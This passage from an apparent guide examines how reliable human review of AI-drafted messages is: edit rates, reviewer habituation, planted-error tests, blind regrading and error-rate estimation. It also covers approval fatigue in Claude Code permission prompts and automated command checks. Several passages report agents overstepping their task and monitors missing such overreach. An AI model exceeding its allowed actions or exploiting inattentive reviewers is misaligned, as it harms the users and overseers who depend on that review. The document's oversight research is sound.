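Doctors' notes provide some of the clearest evidence on how much reviewers differ. Some physicians use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which they then correct and sign. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used such software for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The vendor measured editing as the number of word edits divided by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

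Those two figures cover only 960 notes, 13% of the total, because of technical problems with the vendor's data. Family and internal medicine account for 97% of the 960, and three specialties are missing. The medians could be quite different for the other 6,585 notes.

Average edit distance for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Draft quality alone can't plausibly explain a roughly 36-fold difference, so some of it must come from differences between patients and specialties. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, compared with 8% in family practice, but their drafts don't seem to have been worse. Physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, and all 26 from ear, nose and throat received the top score of 4, while some family practice drafts scored as low as 1.8. Only three ear, nose and throat physicians took part, but the ratings suggest that they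 were rewriting drafts they considered safe.

A dangerous draft may need only a small edit. Physicians found that 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious risk if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the physician's plan, and deleting that instruction would change only a few words.

A larger study found similar differences between editors. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, counted lay and medical terms in drafts and final notes at another Californian hospital system, then grouped 207 clinicians by how much they edited. Most were moderate editors, but 28 made changes about eight times as large and four showed no change in any section. The researchers conclude that specialty norms didn't explain these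 groups. But the difference between specialties only narrowly missed statistical significance, so their test can't rule out a modest effect.

A firm's edit rate can therefore change when its staff rota changes. Suppose one reviewer changes 2% of the words in a typical draft and a colleague changes 60%. If they share the queue equally, the average is 31%. If the first reviewer takes nine drafts in ten, the average falls to 7.8%, even though the agent's writing hasn't changed. If the firm assigns drafts to reviewers at random within each message category, each reviewer gets the same mix over enough drafts, so any lasting gap between their edit rates must come from the reviewers. The firm can then track the agent by comparing each reviewer's edits with their own earlier edits.

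### How far apart two good replies can be

Two experts may write very different replies even when both are right. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the Dartmouth-led analysis of patient messages, measured such differences. The clinicians never saw a draft, so they couldn't anchor on one. The researchers split each clinician's reply into sentences and used a trained model to find content in the AI draft that the clinician wouldn't have to rewrite. They counted reply sentences with no match as expected additions and leftover draft sentences as expected deletions.

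For example, suppose a clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has eight, and two sentences match. The draft covers 40% of what the clinician wanted to write (recall), and 25% of the draft is usable (precision). The study combines the two percentages with a harmonic mean, which gives 31% here, and treats the result as the share of editing work the draft saves.

The best systems scored only 25% to 26%, but one clinician's reply scored just 24% when the researchers used it as the draft for another's. This human comparison covers only 40 messages, each answered by three experts, but it suggests that a low match with one expert's reply isn't good evidence of an error, since other experts' replies don't match it closely either.

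Some of the differences matter, however. When the researchers scored only the kinds of content in a reply, such as reassurance or scheduling, the best system reached 64% and the clinicians 62%. But models without special instructions or training asked patients about their symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. They also gave treatment plans in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. A draft that recommends treatment where a clinician would first have asked a question may have to be replaced entirely, and the overall score doesn't distinguish that case from a difference in phrasing.

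### Coding edits by type and severity

Someone has to read the edits to find out whether they mattered. Reading takes much longer than calculating an edit distance, so a firm would normally read only a sample from each message category. The sample needs to include the smallest edits as well as the largest, because an edit as small as changing "can" to "cannot" can reverse a message's meaning.

Coders first split each pair of texts into single edits. *Actionable Feedback* offers a useful rule: all the changes that a reviewer makes for one reason are one edit, and changes made for different reasons are separate edits. If a reviewer corrects a date and also softens the apology, that is two edits. Each then gets a type:

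| Type | What the reviewer changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A claim about an order, product or policy | "Tuesday" becomes "Thursday" |
| Commitment | What the firm promises or refuses | "can refund" becomes "cannot refund" |
| Omission | Something the customer needed that was missing | The reviewer adds the deadline for returns |
| Recipient | Who gets the message, or whose details are in it | The reviewer removes another customer's address |
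| Tone | Wording that leaves the content alone | The reviewer shortens the greeting |

The severity of an edit has to be judged separately from its size. Minder and colleagues used a common translation scale that weights neutral, minor, major and critical errors at 0, 1, 5 and 25. Its definitions depend largely on whether the reader can understand and use the text. That doesn't suit customer messages well, because a false promise of a refund can be clear. Taylor and colleagues instead asked physicians how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. A firm can likewise ask of each edit whether the customer would have lost money, missed a deadline or seen someone else's data if the draft had gone out as written. On this approach, only major and critical edits count as correcting material errors. The firm should report the number of edits at each level, because in a weighted total 25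 minor edits count the same as one critical edit.

Coders should also note whether the agent could have known what the reviewer added. *Actionable Feedback* draws on 30,000 consultations and estimates that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support. The paper removes such edits from its training data because a model trained on them may learn to make things up. Anyone deciding on promotion still needs to count these edits, because no reviewer will be there afterward to add what the agent couldn't know.

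Two people should code the same edits independently, without seeing the reviewer's name or the edit distance. Many edits are harder to classify than they look. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), doctors explained that they change "due to" to "likely due to" partly for legal protection. One coder might reasonably classify that edit as a change in tone and another as a change in commitment.

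Raw agreement overstates how consistent the coders are, because most edits are harmless and even two careless coders would often agree by chance. Suppose two coders judge 200 edits as material or not. They agree that 20 are material and 160 aren't. Of the other 20, each coder calls a different ten material. Raw agreement is 90%. Each coder called 15% of the edits material, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%. Kappa is the coders' agreement beyond chance divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance, which is (90 − 74.5) ÷ (100 − 74.5), or 0.61. The coders then discuss their disagreements, tighten the definitions and code new edits, and a third person settles any disagreements that remain. The firm should report the kappa from before the discussion, since afterwards the coders will agree on nearly everything.

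In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders sorted 713 edited passages using eleven codes. After training and two rounds of practice, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.57). A firm that uses five types will probably do better, and agreement matters most on whether an edit was material. The coding still showed that the doctors were not mostly polishing the prose. Edits to tests and orders appeared in 40% of the passages and edits to medication in 27%, while language and style accounted for only 7%.

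A language model can do some of the coding. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of 59 error codes for drafted replies to patients, which a model then applied to drafts. On 100 drafts, the model's codes exactly matched a physician's 33% of the time, or 50% when the model was also given staff replies to similar messages. Newer models would probably do better. A firm can check by treating the model as one more coder and calculating its agreement with the human coders.

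### Errors that leave no edit

Even perfect coding of edits covers only the errors that someone corrected. If a reviewer sends a faulty draft unchanged, it has the same record as a flawless one, with an edit distance of 0, a similarity of 100% and no edits to code.

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 40 had a material error and reviewers caught 30 of them. Coders who read every edit and every discarded draft would find only those 30 and estimate the error rate at 3%, when it is really 4%. If the reviewers became careless and caught only ten, the same method would give 1%, and the agent would appear to have improved. In the earlier notation, coding measures *e* × *d* rather than *e*.

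Reviewers are especially likely to miss omissions. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking software, point out that a reviewer can correct a wrong statement on reading it but has to notice on their own that something is missing. Omissions were also the most common error in the drafts Taylor and colleagues studied, affecting 18% of them.

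An edit can also introduce an error. Minder and colleagues' scheme accounts for this by sorting outcomes into five groups: faults corrected well, faults corrected badly, faults left alone, sound passages changed harmlessly and sound passages made worse. Coders can identify all but the faults left alone by checking each edit against the facts. Those faults made up 14% of the cases for the specialists and 30% for the translators, and the annotators found them only because they compared the whole text, including the unedited parts, with the English original.

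## Testing whether reviewers read what they approve

Reviewers who send drafts without reading them raise the acceptance rate and lower the average edit distance. Because both figures depend on how much the reviewers read, a low edit distance doesn't confirm that a high acceptance rate is deserved, though a manager may take it that way.

### Why the two metrics can't check each other

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, reviewers caught 30 of the 40 material errors and made 96 needless changes, so 874 drafts went out unedited. Suppose the same reviewers read only every second draft and send the rest after only a glance. They catch 15 errors and make 48 needless changes, so 937 drafts go out unedited and the average edit distance across all drafts falls by half.

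A better agent whose reviewers read every draft would produce almost the same log. If only 20 drafts had a material error, and reviewers wanted to change 5% of the sound drafts instead of 10%, they would send 936 drafts unedited.

| | Sent unedited | Changed or discarded | Faulty drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every draft | 874 | 126 | 10 |
| Reviewers read every second draft | 937 | 63 | 25 |
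| Better agent, and reviewers read every draft | 936 | 64 | 5 |

The firm's log has no column for faulty drafts that were sent. Customers of the inattentive team get five times as many wrong messages as customers of the better agent, even though the metrics for the two are nearly identical.

If reviewers read a share *r* of the drafts, and *d* and *f* describe what they do with the drafts they read, then:

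unedited acceptance rate = 1 − *r* × (*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

The average edit distance is also proportional to *r*. Both metrics improve when *r* falls, so their agreement isn't evidence that the drafts are good. At *r* = 0, both reach their best possible values, an acceptance rate of 100% and an edit distance of 0.

### Permission prompts in a coding tool

Claude Code is a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a rate of 97%. Users were much more critical of the plans the agent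 presented for approval, rejecting 39% of them.

Users don't approve everything the agent shows them, but these figures don't show whether they missed anything. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97% of commands are harmless, 97% may be the right approval rate. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one only because they want a different approach. To find out whether users approve carelessly, someone has to know which prompts they should have refused.

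An experiment that Anthropic reported with those figures met this condition. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

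Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, in which a model examines each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The commands that got past the automated check were also harder for people to catch. Testers refused six of the 116 it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Adding the testers' refusals to the automated blocks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

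The 13.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate of a support team's own detection rate. Anthropic makes the automated check, commissioned the study and used the result to justify turning the check on by default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

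The fall from 17% to 5% also needs some caution because the two figures come from different people. Each tester saw one dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that saw the command late may have included more of them.

A reviewer who misses an error may not have read the draft, or may have read it and had no practical way to check it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems, and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves such a prompt may have read all of it. A customer email is easier to understand than a command, but a support worker still has to open the order record to find out that "Tuesday" should be "Thursday".

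Detection also varies a lot between experiments, so a firm that wants to know its own detection rate will have to measure it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task. They stopped about 60%, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. Another group, which could set rules in advance and saw a different selection of actions, stopped only 33%.

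People reviewing AI output don't always click "approve". Clinicians at NYU Langone used fewer than a fifth of the AI drafts they saw as a starting point for their replies. A clinician who ignores a draft can write the reply without it, whereas a developer who refuses a command may hold up the task. Inattentive people probably choose whatever keeps the work moving, which means clicking "send" in a helpdesk where the draft already fills the reply box.

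### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may well be worse.

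However, about 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected requests. This is sensible when attention is limited, but it means that errors in messages that look routine, such as a wrong date in a reply about a delivery, get the least scrutiny.

Salerno and colleagues argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" shouldn't by itself count as evidence that a user wants the software to make the same decision in future, because the clicks may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. One developer with a three-hour deadline described skipping the reading and testing the result afterwards. The argument also applies to promotion, which uses past approvals to justify removing the approval step.

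Heavy approval may not mean that oversight has lapsed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. It concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. This is plausible for coding tasks, which a developer can stop halfway through, but less reassuring for email, because a reviewer can't interrupt a message after sending it.

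### How code reviewers changed over seven months

Habits can also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had written for public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten of the agents' proposed changes. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

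52% of reviewers became more approving between the earlier and later halves of their own reviews, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

General leniency can't explain the rise in approval of agents' code. To test that explanation, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers were approving agents' code about ten percentage points more often.

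The comparison doesn't rule out that the agents improved, though. All four main agents received updates during 2025. If their code got better, approval would rise for agents' code but not for human code, which is what happened. Reviewers would then have had good reason to trust the agents more.

As one piece of evidence against this explanation, Yu and colleagues report that approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done rather than the calendar date, whereas the effects of agent updates should track the date. But the two are hard to separate, because a person's review count rises over time and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and assigned it more of those. The code would then improve with a reviewer's experience, without anyone becoming careless.

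Their other evidence is the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers whose trust had risen for good reasons would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers often comment to request changes, and even a fully attentive reviewer would request fewer on better code. Edit distance in a draft queue has the same weakness, since it also falls both when the work improves and when reviewers stop looking.

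The researchers favour habituation but say they can't exclude the other explanation, because they didn't measure code quality directly. For a promotion decision, the reviewers' motives matter less than whether they still check. A reviewer who checks less because the agent has earned their trust is behaving reasonably, but their later approvals are weaker evidence of the drafts' quality than their earlier ones.

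In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs of habituation in the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. They measured vocabulary variety, information per word, references to specific code and how often comments asked for action. None of the four declined steadily with experience. Average comment length also stayed at about 17.5 words, so reviewers seem to have written fewer comments without putting less into each one.

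Sentence embeddings did show a change, with each person's later comments differing more from their earlier ones than two random groups of the same comments differed from each other. But people often write several comments about the same code in a short period, so splitting the comments by date could produce some of that difference even if their attention never changed. A classifier using the embeddings scored 0.74 on a common accuracy measure, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "late". Yu and colleagues also found that changes in approval tended to come before changes in wording, so wording is unlikely to give a reliable early warning.

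### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct test of a reviewer is to show them a draft that the firm knows is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such items "canaries" and cite research on airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. In a draft queue, the test could work like this:

1. Someone takes a real draft that a careful grader has confirmed as sound and changes one thing in it. They might alter a date, turn "can" into "cannot", remove the deadline for returns or add another customer's address.
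2. The software puts the altered draft in the queue at a random point in the shift and blocks it from going out.
3. If the reviewer presses send, the screen says that this was a test and shows the original draft for review, so the customer still gets an answer.
4. The log records whether the reviewer dealt with the planted fault. A reviewer who shortens the greeting and leaves the wrong date has edited the draft but missed the error.
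5. The firm leaves planted drafts out of its acceptance and edit rates.

The firm should first try the block on an internal address, because a planted error that reaches a customer is a real error.

Suppose ten reviewers each handle 1,000 drafts a month, and the firm plants ten errors for each of them. If they catch 60 of the 100, the team's detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish an attentive team from one that catches 14%. For a single reviewer who catches six out of ten, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so one month's results are very weak evidence about an individual. Mitchell and colleagues describe missed canaries (planted errors) as direct evidence of degraded judgement, but even a reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 65% chance of missing at least one of the ten.

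The result also depends on which errors the firm plants. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong dates and 30% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 60%. But if four in five of the agent's real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong dates, the true rate is 42%. The firm should report the rate for each type separately and plant errors in the proportions that graders have found in real drafts.

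Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the automated check in Claude Code missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 cases from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so the comparison is only suggestive. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Reviewers may likewise be better at catching errors that are obvious from the text than errors that depend on what the customer agreed to earlier.

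Testing can make reviewers more alert. In a category where one real draft in 1,000 has a material error, planting one faulty draft in every 100 makes errors eleven times as common. Reviewers who meet errors that often, and hear about each one they miss, will probably read more carefully than usual. They may also learn to recognise the tests, for instance if planted drafts arrive without the usual ticket history. Or they may protect themselves by discarding anything doubtful, which raises both the catch rate and the rate of needless edits. The firm should therefore check whether reviewers are also changing more sound drafts.

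To find out why reviewers missed an error, the firm can later mix the missed drafts with correct ones and ask the same people to look for faults. If they now find the error, they probably weren't reading closely the first time. If they still miss it, they may lack the knowledge or records to judge it, in which case telling them to concentrate won't help.

### Time on the draft

At 250 words a minute, a 150-word draft takes 36 seconds to read. A reviewer who sends it after four seconds would have had to read at 2,250 words a minute to finish it. A firm can do this calculation for every draft without interrupting anyone, and it gives an upper limit on how much the reviewer could have read.

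Review time has to be measured as the time a reviewer has the draft open and is using it. Among the code reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, while reviewers left fewer comments. Most of the extra time was probably spent waiting in a queue, but a manager who saw only the timestamps could have concluded that reviewers were taking more than three times as much care.

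Even active time can mislead. A draft may stay open while the reviewer answers the phone, and a reviewer who knows a standard delivery reply by heart may need only a few seconds to compare one date with the order record. It therefore helps to compare reading times across drafts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. A reviewer who spends six seconds each on a 40-word reply and a 300-word reply is unlikely to be reading the longer one.

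Even a reviewer who reads the whole draft can't spot the mistake about the parcel without looking at the order. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A helpdesk could do this by logging whether reviewers opened the order or the refund policy before sending the message.

Reviewers can easily satisfy these measures without reviewing the drafts. If a firm disables the send button for 30 seconds, some reviewers will do something else while they wait. If it counts opened records, they can open and close each record without reading it. Review times are most informative before reviewers have a reason to adjust them, and a very short time is better evidence that a reviewer was inattentive than a long time is that the reviewer was careful.

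### Long runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues recommend "streak audits", in which a second person checks the work of a reviewer who has approved many items in a row. A sudden run of approvals can reveal a bad afternoon that a monthly average hides. But long runs also happen by chance, more often than most people expect.

A careful reviewer can approve many drafts in a row without editing any. If the reviewer changes or discards 12.6% of drafts, as in the example above, the chance that any particular 30 drafts in a row go out unedited is 0.874³⁰, or 1.8%. But a run can begin at many points in 1,000 drafts, so the reviewer will have about two runs of at least 30 on average. A run of at least 50 has about a 13% chance of appearing somewhere in 1,000 drafts. In a team of ten equally careful reviewers, each reviewing 1,000 drafts, the chance that at least one has such a run is about 76%.

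These figures assume that every draft has the same chance of needing a change. In real queues that chance varies. A courier's delay, for example, can bring in 80 nearly identical questions in one morning, all with an easy answer. A firm should therefore decide separately for each message category how many unedited approvals in a row trigger an audit, based on how often drafts in that category need changes. When a run passes that limit, someone should reread its drafts before judging the reviewer.

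Reviewers who know about the rule can end a run by changing a comma every 20 drafts. This hides their inattention and contaminates the edit log with light edits that look like signs of reading. Auditors can check whether cosmetic edits become more common just before a run reaches the trigger length.

### Comparing reviewers with each other

If drafts within a category are assigned to reviewers at random, the reviewers' acceptance and edit rates can be compared. A reviewer who sends 99% of drafts unedited while colleagues send 85% deserves a closer look.

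A reviewer who edits unusually few drafts may be the best on the team. Suppose Ana changes 4% of her drafts and catches nine of ten planted errors, while Ben changes 20% and catches three. Ben looks more diligent in the log, but most of his edits are matters of taste, while Ana checks the facts and leaves the style alone. Edit rates should therefore appear alongside planted-error results, with enough planted errors per person for a meaningful comparison.

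Comparing reviewers with each other also fails when they all have the same habit. If all ten approve drafts without reading them, their acceptance rates will all be near 100% and nobody will stand out. Comparing each reviewer with their own earlier record can help, particularly comparing the start of a shift with the end. If drafts arrive in random order, a drop in overrides late in the shift is hard to attribute to the agent. A drop over six months, however, could come from a better agent, as with the code reviewers.

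Publishing the comparison will probably make reviewers more alike. Those at either extreme have an incentive to move towards the average, by adding edits they think unnecessary or skipping edits they think necessary. The spread then narrows without reviewers getting any better at detecting problems.

### Rereading drafts that reviewers accepted

Planted errors test whether reviewers catch faults that the firm invented. To find the real faults that reviewers missed, someone has to reread drafts that went out unedited. This second reader should grade each draft without knowing what the first reviewer decided. A sample of only accepted drafts would reveal that decision, so it should also include the original versions of drafts that reviewers edited or discarded.

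Missed errors may be rare even when reviewers are fairly careless, so a small sample can be falsely reassuring. In the original example, 10 of the 874 unedited drafts were faulty. A random sample of 100 would contain about one faulty draft on average, but has about a 30% chance of containing none. With a sample of 300, the chance of finding none is below 2%.

The second reader needs the records as they stood when the reviewer sent the draft. If the order record said Friday at the time but the parcel has since arrived on Thursday, a draft that promised Thursday will look right. Second readers get tired too, and both people may miss an omission in an accepted draft. The firm can plant a few errors in the second reader's sample to measure how often the second reader misses them. The results also help in calculating the agent's real error rate, which requires an estimate of how many errors reviewers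 catch.

Reviewers who know that someone will reread the drafts may be more careful, or they may be less careful if they assume a colleague will catch what they miss. If the firm rereads 5% of drafts, it should tell reviewers that nobody will reread the other 95%, and that the rereading happens after the customer has received the message.

### The evidence proposed for financial firms

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what an agent may do and how well its controls work. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. The proposal grades autonomy from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without asking anyone. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain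 or meets a defined hazard.

A firm can't claim T2 just because its software has an approval button. If the logs consistently show that people accept the agent's output reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3. By the same reasoning, a firm whose reviewers send every customer message unread has already let the agent work largely on its own, without deciding to.

They ask for the following evidence that human approval is real:

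| Evidence | Equivalent in a draft queue |
|---|---|
| Approval latency | Active time between opening a draft and sending it |
| Edit rate | Share of drafts that reviewers change |
| Rejection rate | Share of opened drafts that reviewers discard |
| Resource display | The screen shows which customer, address and order the reply concerns |
| Consequence display | The screen shows what the reply commits the firm to, such as a £40 refund |
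| Sampled review quality | A second person regrades a random sample of reviewed drafts |
| Habituation testing | Planted errors, with sending blocked |

The two items about the screen are a useful addition because they concern whether a reviewer had a fair chance of spotting the error. Checking the order date takes a second when it appears beside the draft, but even conscientious people will sometimes skip the check when the date is three clicks away in another system.

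Regrading and planted errors should carry more weight than latency, edit rate and rejection rate. Those three measures come from the same clicks, and a reviewer can get respectable values for all of them by waiting a little and making an occasional trivial change. Regrading and planted errors are harder to pass that way because someone other than the reviewer knows, or works out, whether the draft was right. A firm with little time for testing should start with those two.

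Hsu and colleagues don't set pass marks for these indicators, and they say the link between the indicators and an autonomy grade still needs field testing. Their open research questions include which patterns in an approval log show careful review. They also ask whether complacency tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. A reviewer who catches planted date errors might still miss a serious but unusual complaint.

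These tests also put employees under surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a firm could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that the measures become unreliable once people have a reason to aim for them (Goodhart's law). Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Staff should know in advance that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. Keeping the results out of decisions about pay and discipline also helps keep the evidence reliable, because reviewers have less reason to game the measures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

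Too heavy a workload may also cause a low catch rate. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs about 50 seconds to read a 60-word question and a 150-word draft, before opening any records. A target of 80 drafts an hour allows 45 seconds for each draft.

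## Estimating how often the agent's drafts are wrong

Once a firm promotes a message category, every faulty draft in it reaches a customer. The promotion decision therefore depends more on the draft error rate, *e*, than on how many faulty drafts reviewers miss today. The log records neither number, but a simple formula links *e* to the unedited acceptance rate and shows what else the firm has to measure.

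### The acceptance formula

A draft can go out unedited in two ways. It may be sound, and the reviewer leaves it alone. The share of drafts like this is (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*), which is the share that are sound multiplied by the share of sound drafts that reviewers don't change needlessly. Or the draft may contain a material error that the reviewer misses, and the share of those is *e*(1 − *d*). The unedited acceptance rate, *A*, is the sum:

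*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

In the running example of 1,000 drafts, 960 are sound, and reviewers send 864 of them unedited. The other 40 are faulty, and reviewers miss the errors in 10, so 874 drafts go out unedited. *d* and *f* cover all drafts, read or unread, so a faulty draft that a reviewer sends without reading counts as a missed error.

The formula assumes that a draft with a missed error always goes out unedited. But a reviewer may shorten the greeting and overlook a wrong date. If that happened to one of the ten drafts with missed errors, *A* would fall from 87.4% to 87.3%, and customers would still get ten wrong messages. This matters little when missed errors are rare, but it matters more for a team that misses many.

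In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use the same equation for a language model that judges another model's answers, and extend it to human judges who make mistakes. They note that one judgement per answer generally isn't enough to work out how many answers are correct if nobody knows how reliable the judges are.

### Two agents with the same acceptance rate

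Two firms each report that reviewers send 95% of drafts unedited. The first has a good agent and careful reviewers, and the second has a poor agent and reviewers who miss most of its errors.

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate, *e* | 1% | 20% |
| Detection rate, *d* | 90% | 20% |
| Needless edit rate, *f* | 4.1% | 1.25% |
| Drafts sent unedited, per 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
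| Faulty messages sent under review, per 1,000 | 1 | 160 |
| Faulty messages sent after promotion, per 1,000 | 10 | 200 |

Letting the agent send messages on its own adds 9 faulty messages per 1,000 at the first firm and 40 at the second. Both increases are within the 5% bound set by the acceptance rate, but the second firm's customers were already getting 160 faulty messages per 1,000.

In more extreme cases, a 95% acceptance rate could come from an agent that never makes a material error, if reviewers needlessly change 5% of its drafts, or from one that is wrong every time, if reviewers catch only 5% of its errors. So the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to determine *e*. Complaints would probably reveal the errors of the second firm's agent eventually, but they are separate evidence, and a customer who gets the wrong returns deadline may not know it is wrong.

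The edits do differ between the two firms. At the first, only 9 of the roughly 50 edited drafts contained a material error, compared with 40 of 50 at the second. Someone who read the edits would see that the second firm's agent had a problem, but would find errors in only 4% of all its drafts, a fifth of the true rate.

### Blind regrading

The most direct way to estimate *e* is to have people grade a random sample of the agent's original drafts. The sample should include drafts that reviewers discarded or never opened, because the agent would have sent those too. Graders work blind and use the records as they stood at the time, as they do when rereading accepted drafts.

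If graders find a material error in 12 of 300 drafts, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. The firm can then check how reviewers handled the same drafts. If they stopped or corrected nine of the 12, the estimated detection rate is 75%, but the 95% interval is wide, about 47% to 91%, because there are so few faulty drafts. The firm can estimate the needless edit rate from the other 288 drafts.

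Knowing an earlier verdict can change what a second reader finds. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* discusses a study of a programme in which two people read each scan. The programme detected 83.1% of cancers when the second reader didn't know the first reader's decision, and 75.5% when they did. False-positive referrals were also higher when the second reader didn't know, at 2.6% compared with 2.2%. The programme recalled every patient on whom the readers disagreed, so these figures may not apply where a third person settles disagreements. A carelessly designed form can also reveal an earlier verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied whether AI-recommended items exist in a catalogue, and its form for human labels displayed an AI judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards the judge's verdict.

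Graders should mark errors without having to fix them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from emissions tables. Those who had to supply a correction for anything they marked as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Reviewers in a draft queue have the same incentive to let faults pass, because flagging one means more work.

Even blind graders may disagree about what is wrong. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate drafts from three AI systems for 51 patient messages. The clinicians could open the patients' records, and saw the drafts in random order without knowing which system wrote them. Their agreement was reasonably good on empathy (a weighted kappa of 0.61) but weak on correctness (0.25), the rating closest to what a firm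 needs for *e*. Kappa can be low partly because most drafts get similar scores, but the result is still a reason to have two people grade each draft and a third settle disagreements. Amit RG (2026), founder of the helpdesk company Richpanel, treats such disagreements as gaps in policy that the firm should settle before scoring the case. For example, if two experienced people disagree about whether a late return qualifies for a refund, the agent has no clear rule to follow.

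### Weighting a sample that isn't random

A firm may want to grade more of the drafts that are likely to be wrong. In the running example, 10 of 874 unedited drafts and 30 of 126 changed or discarded ones are faulty. If graders read 100 from each group, they will find errors in about 1.1% of the first and 24% of the second. The simple average is 12.5%, three times the true rate. Weighting each group by its share of all drafts gives the right answer:

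0.874 × 1.1% + 0.126 × 24% ≈ 4%

In the patient-message research, the physician who checked 100 AI drafts for Chen and colleagues found errors in 57 of them. That 57% is not an estimate of how often the drafts were wrong, because the researchers drew half of the 100 from drafts that an automated checker had flagged, and the checker flagged only about a fifth of the full set of 1,570. The researchers also counted lack of empathy and messages that were too short as errors, so many of the 57 may have had no material error.

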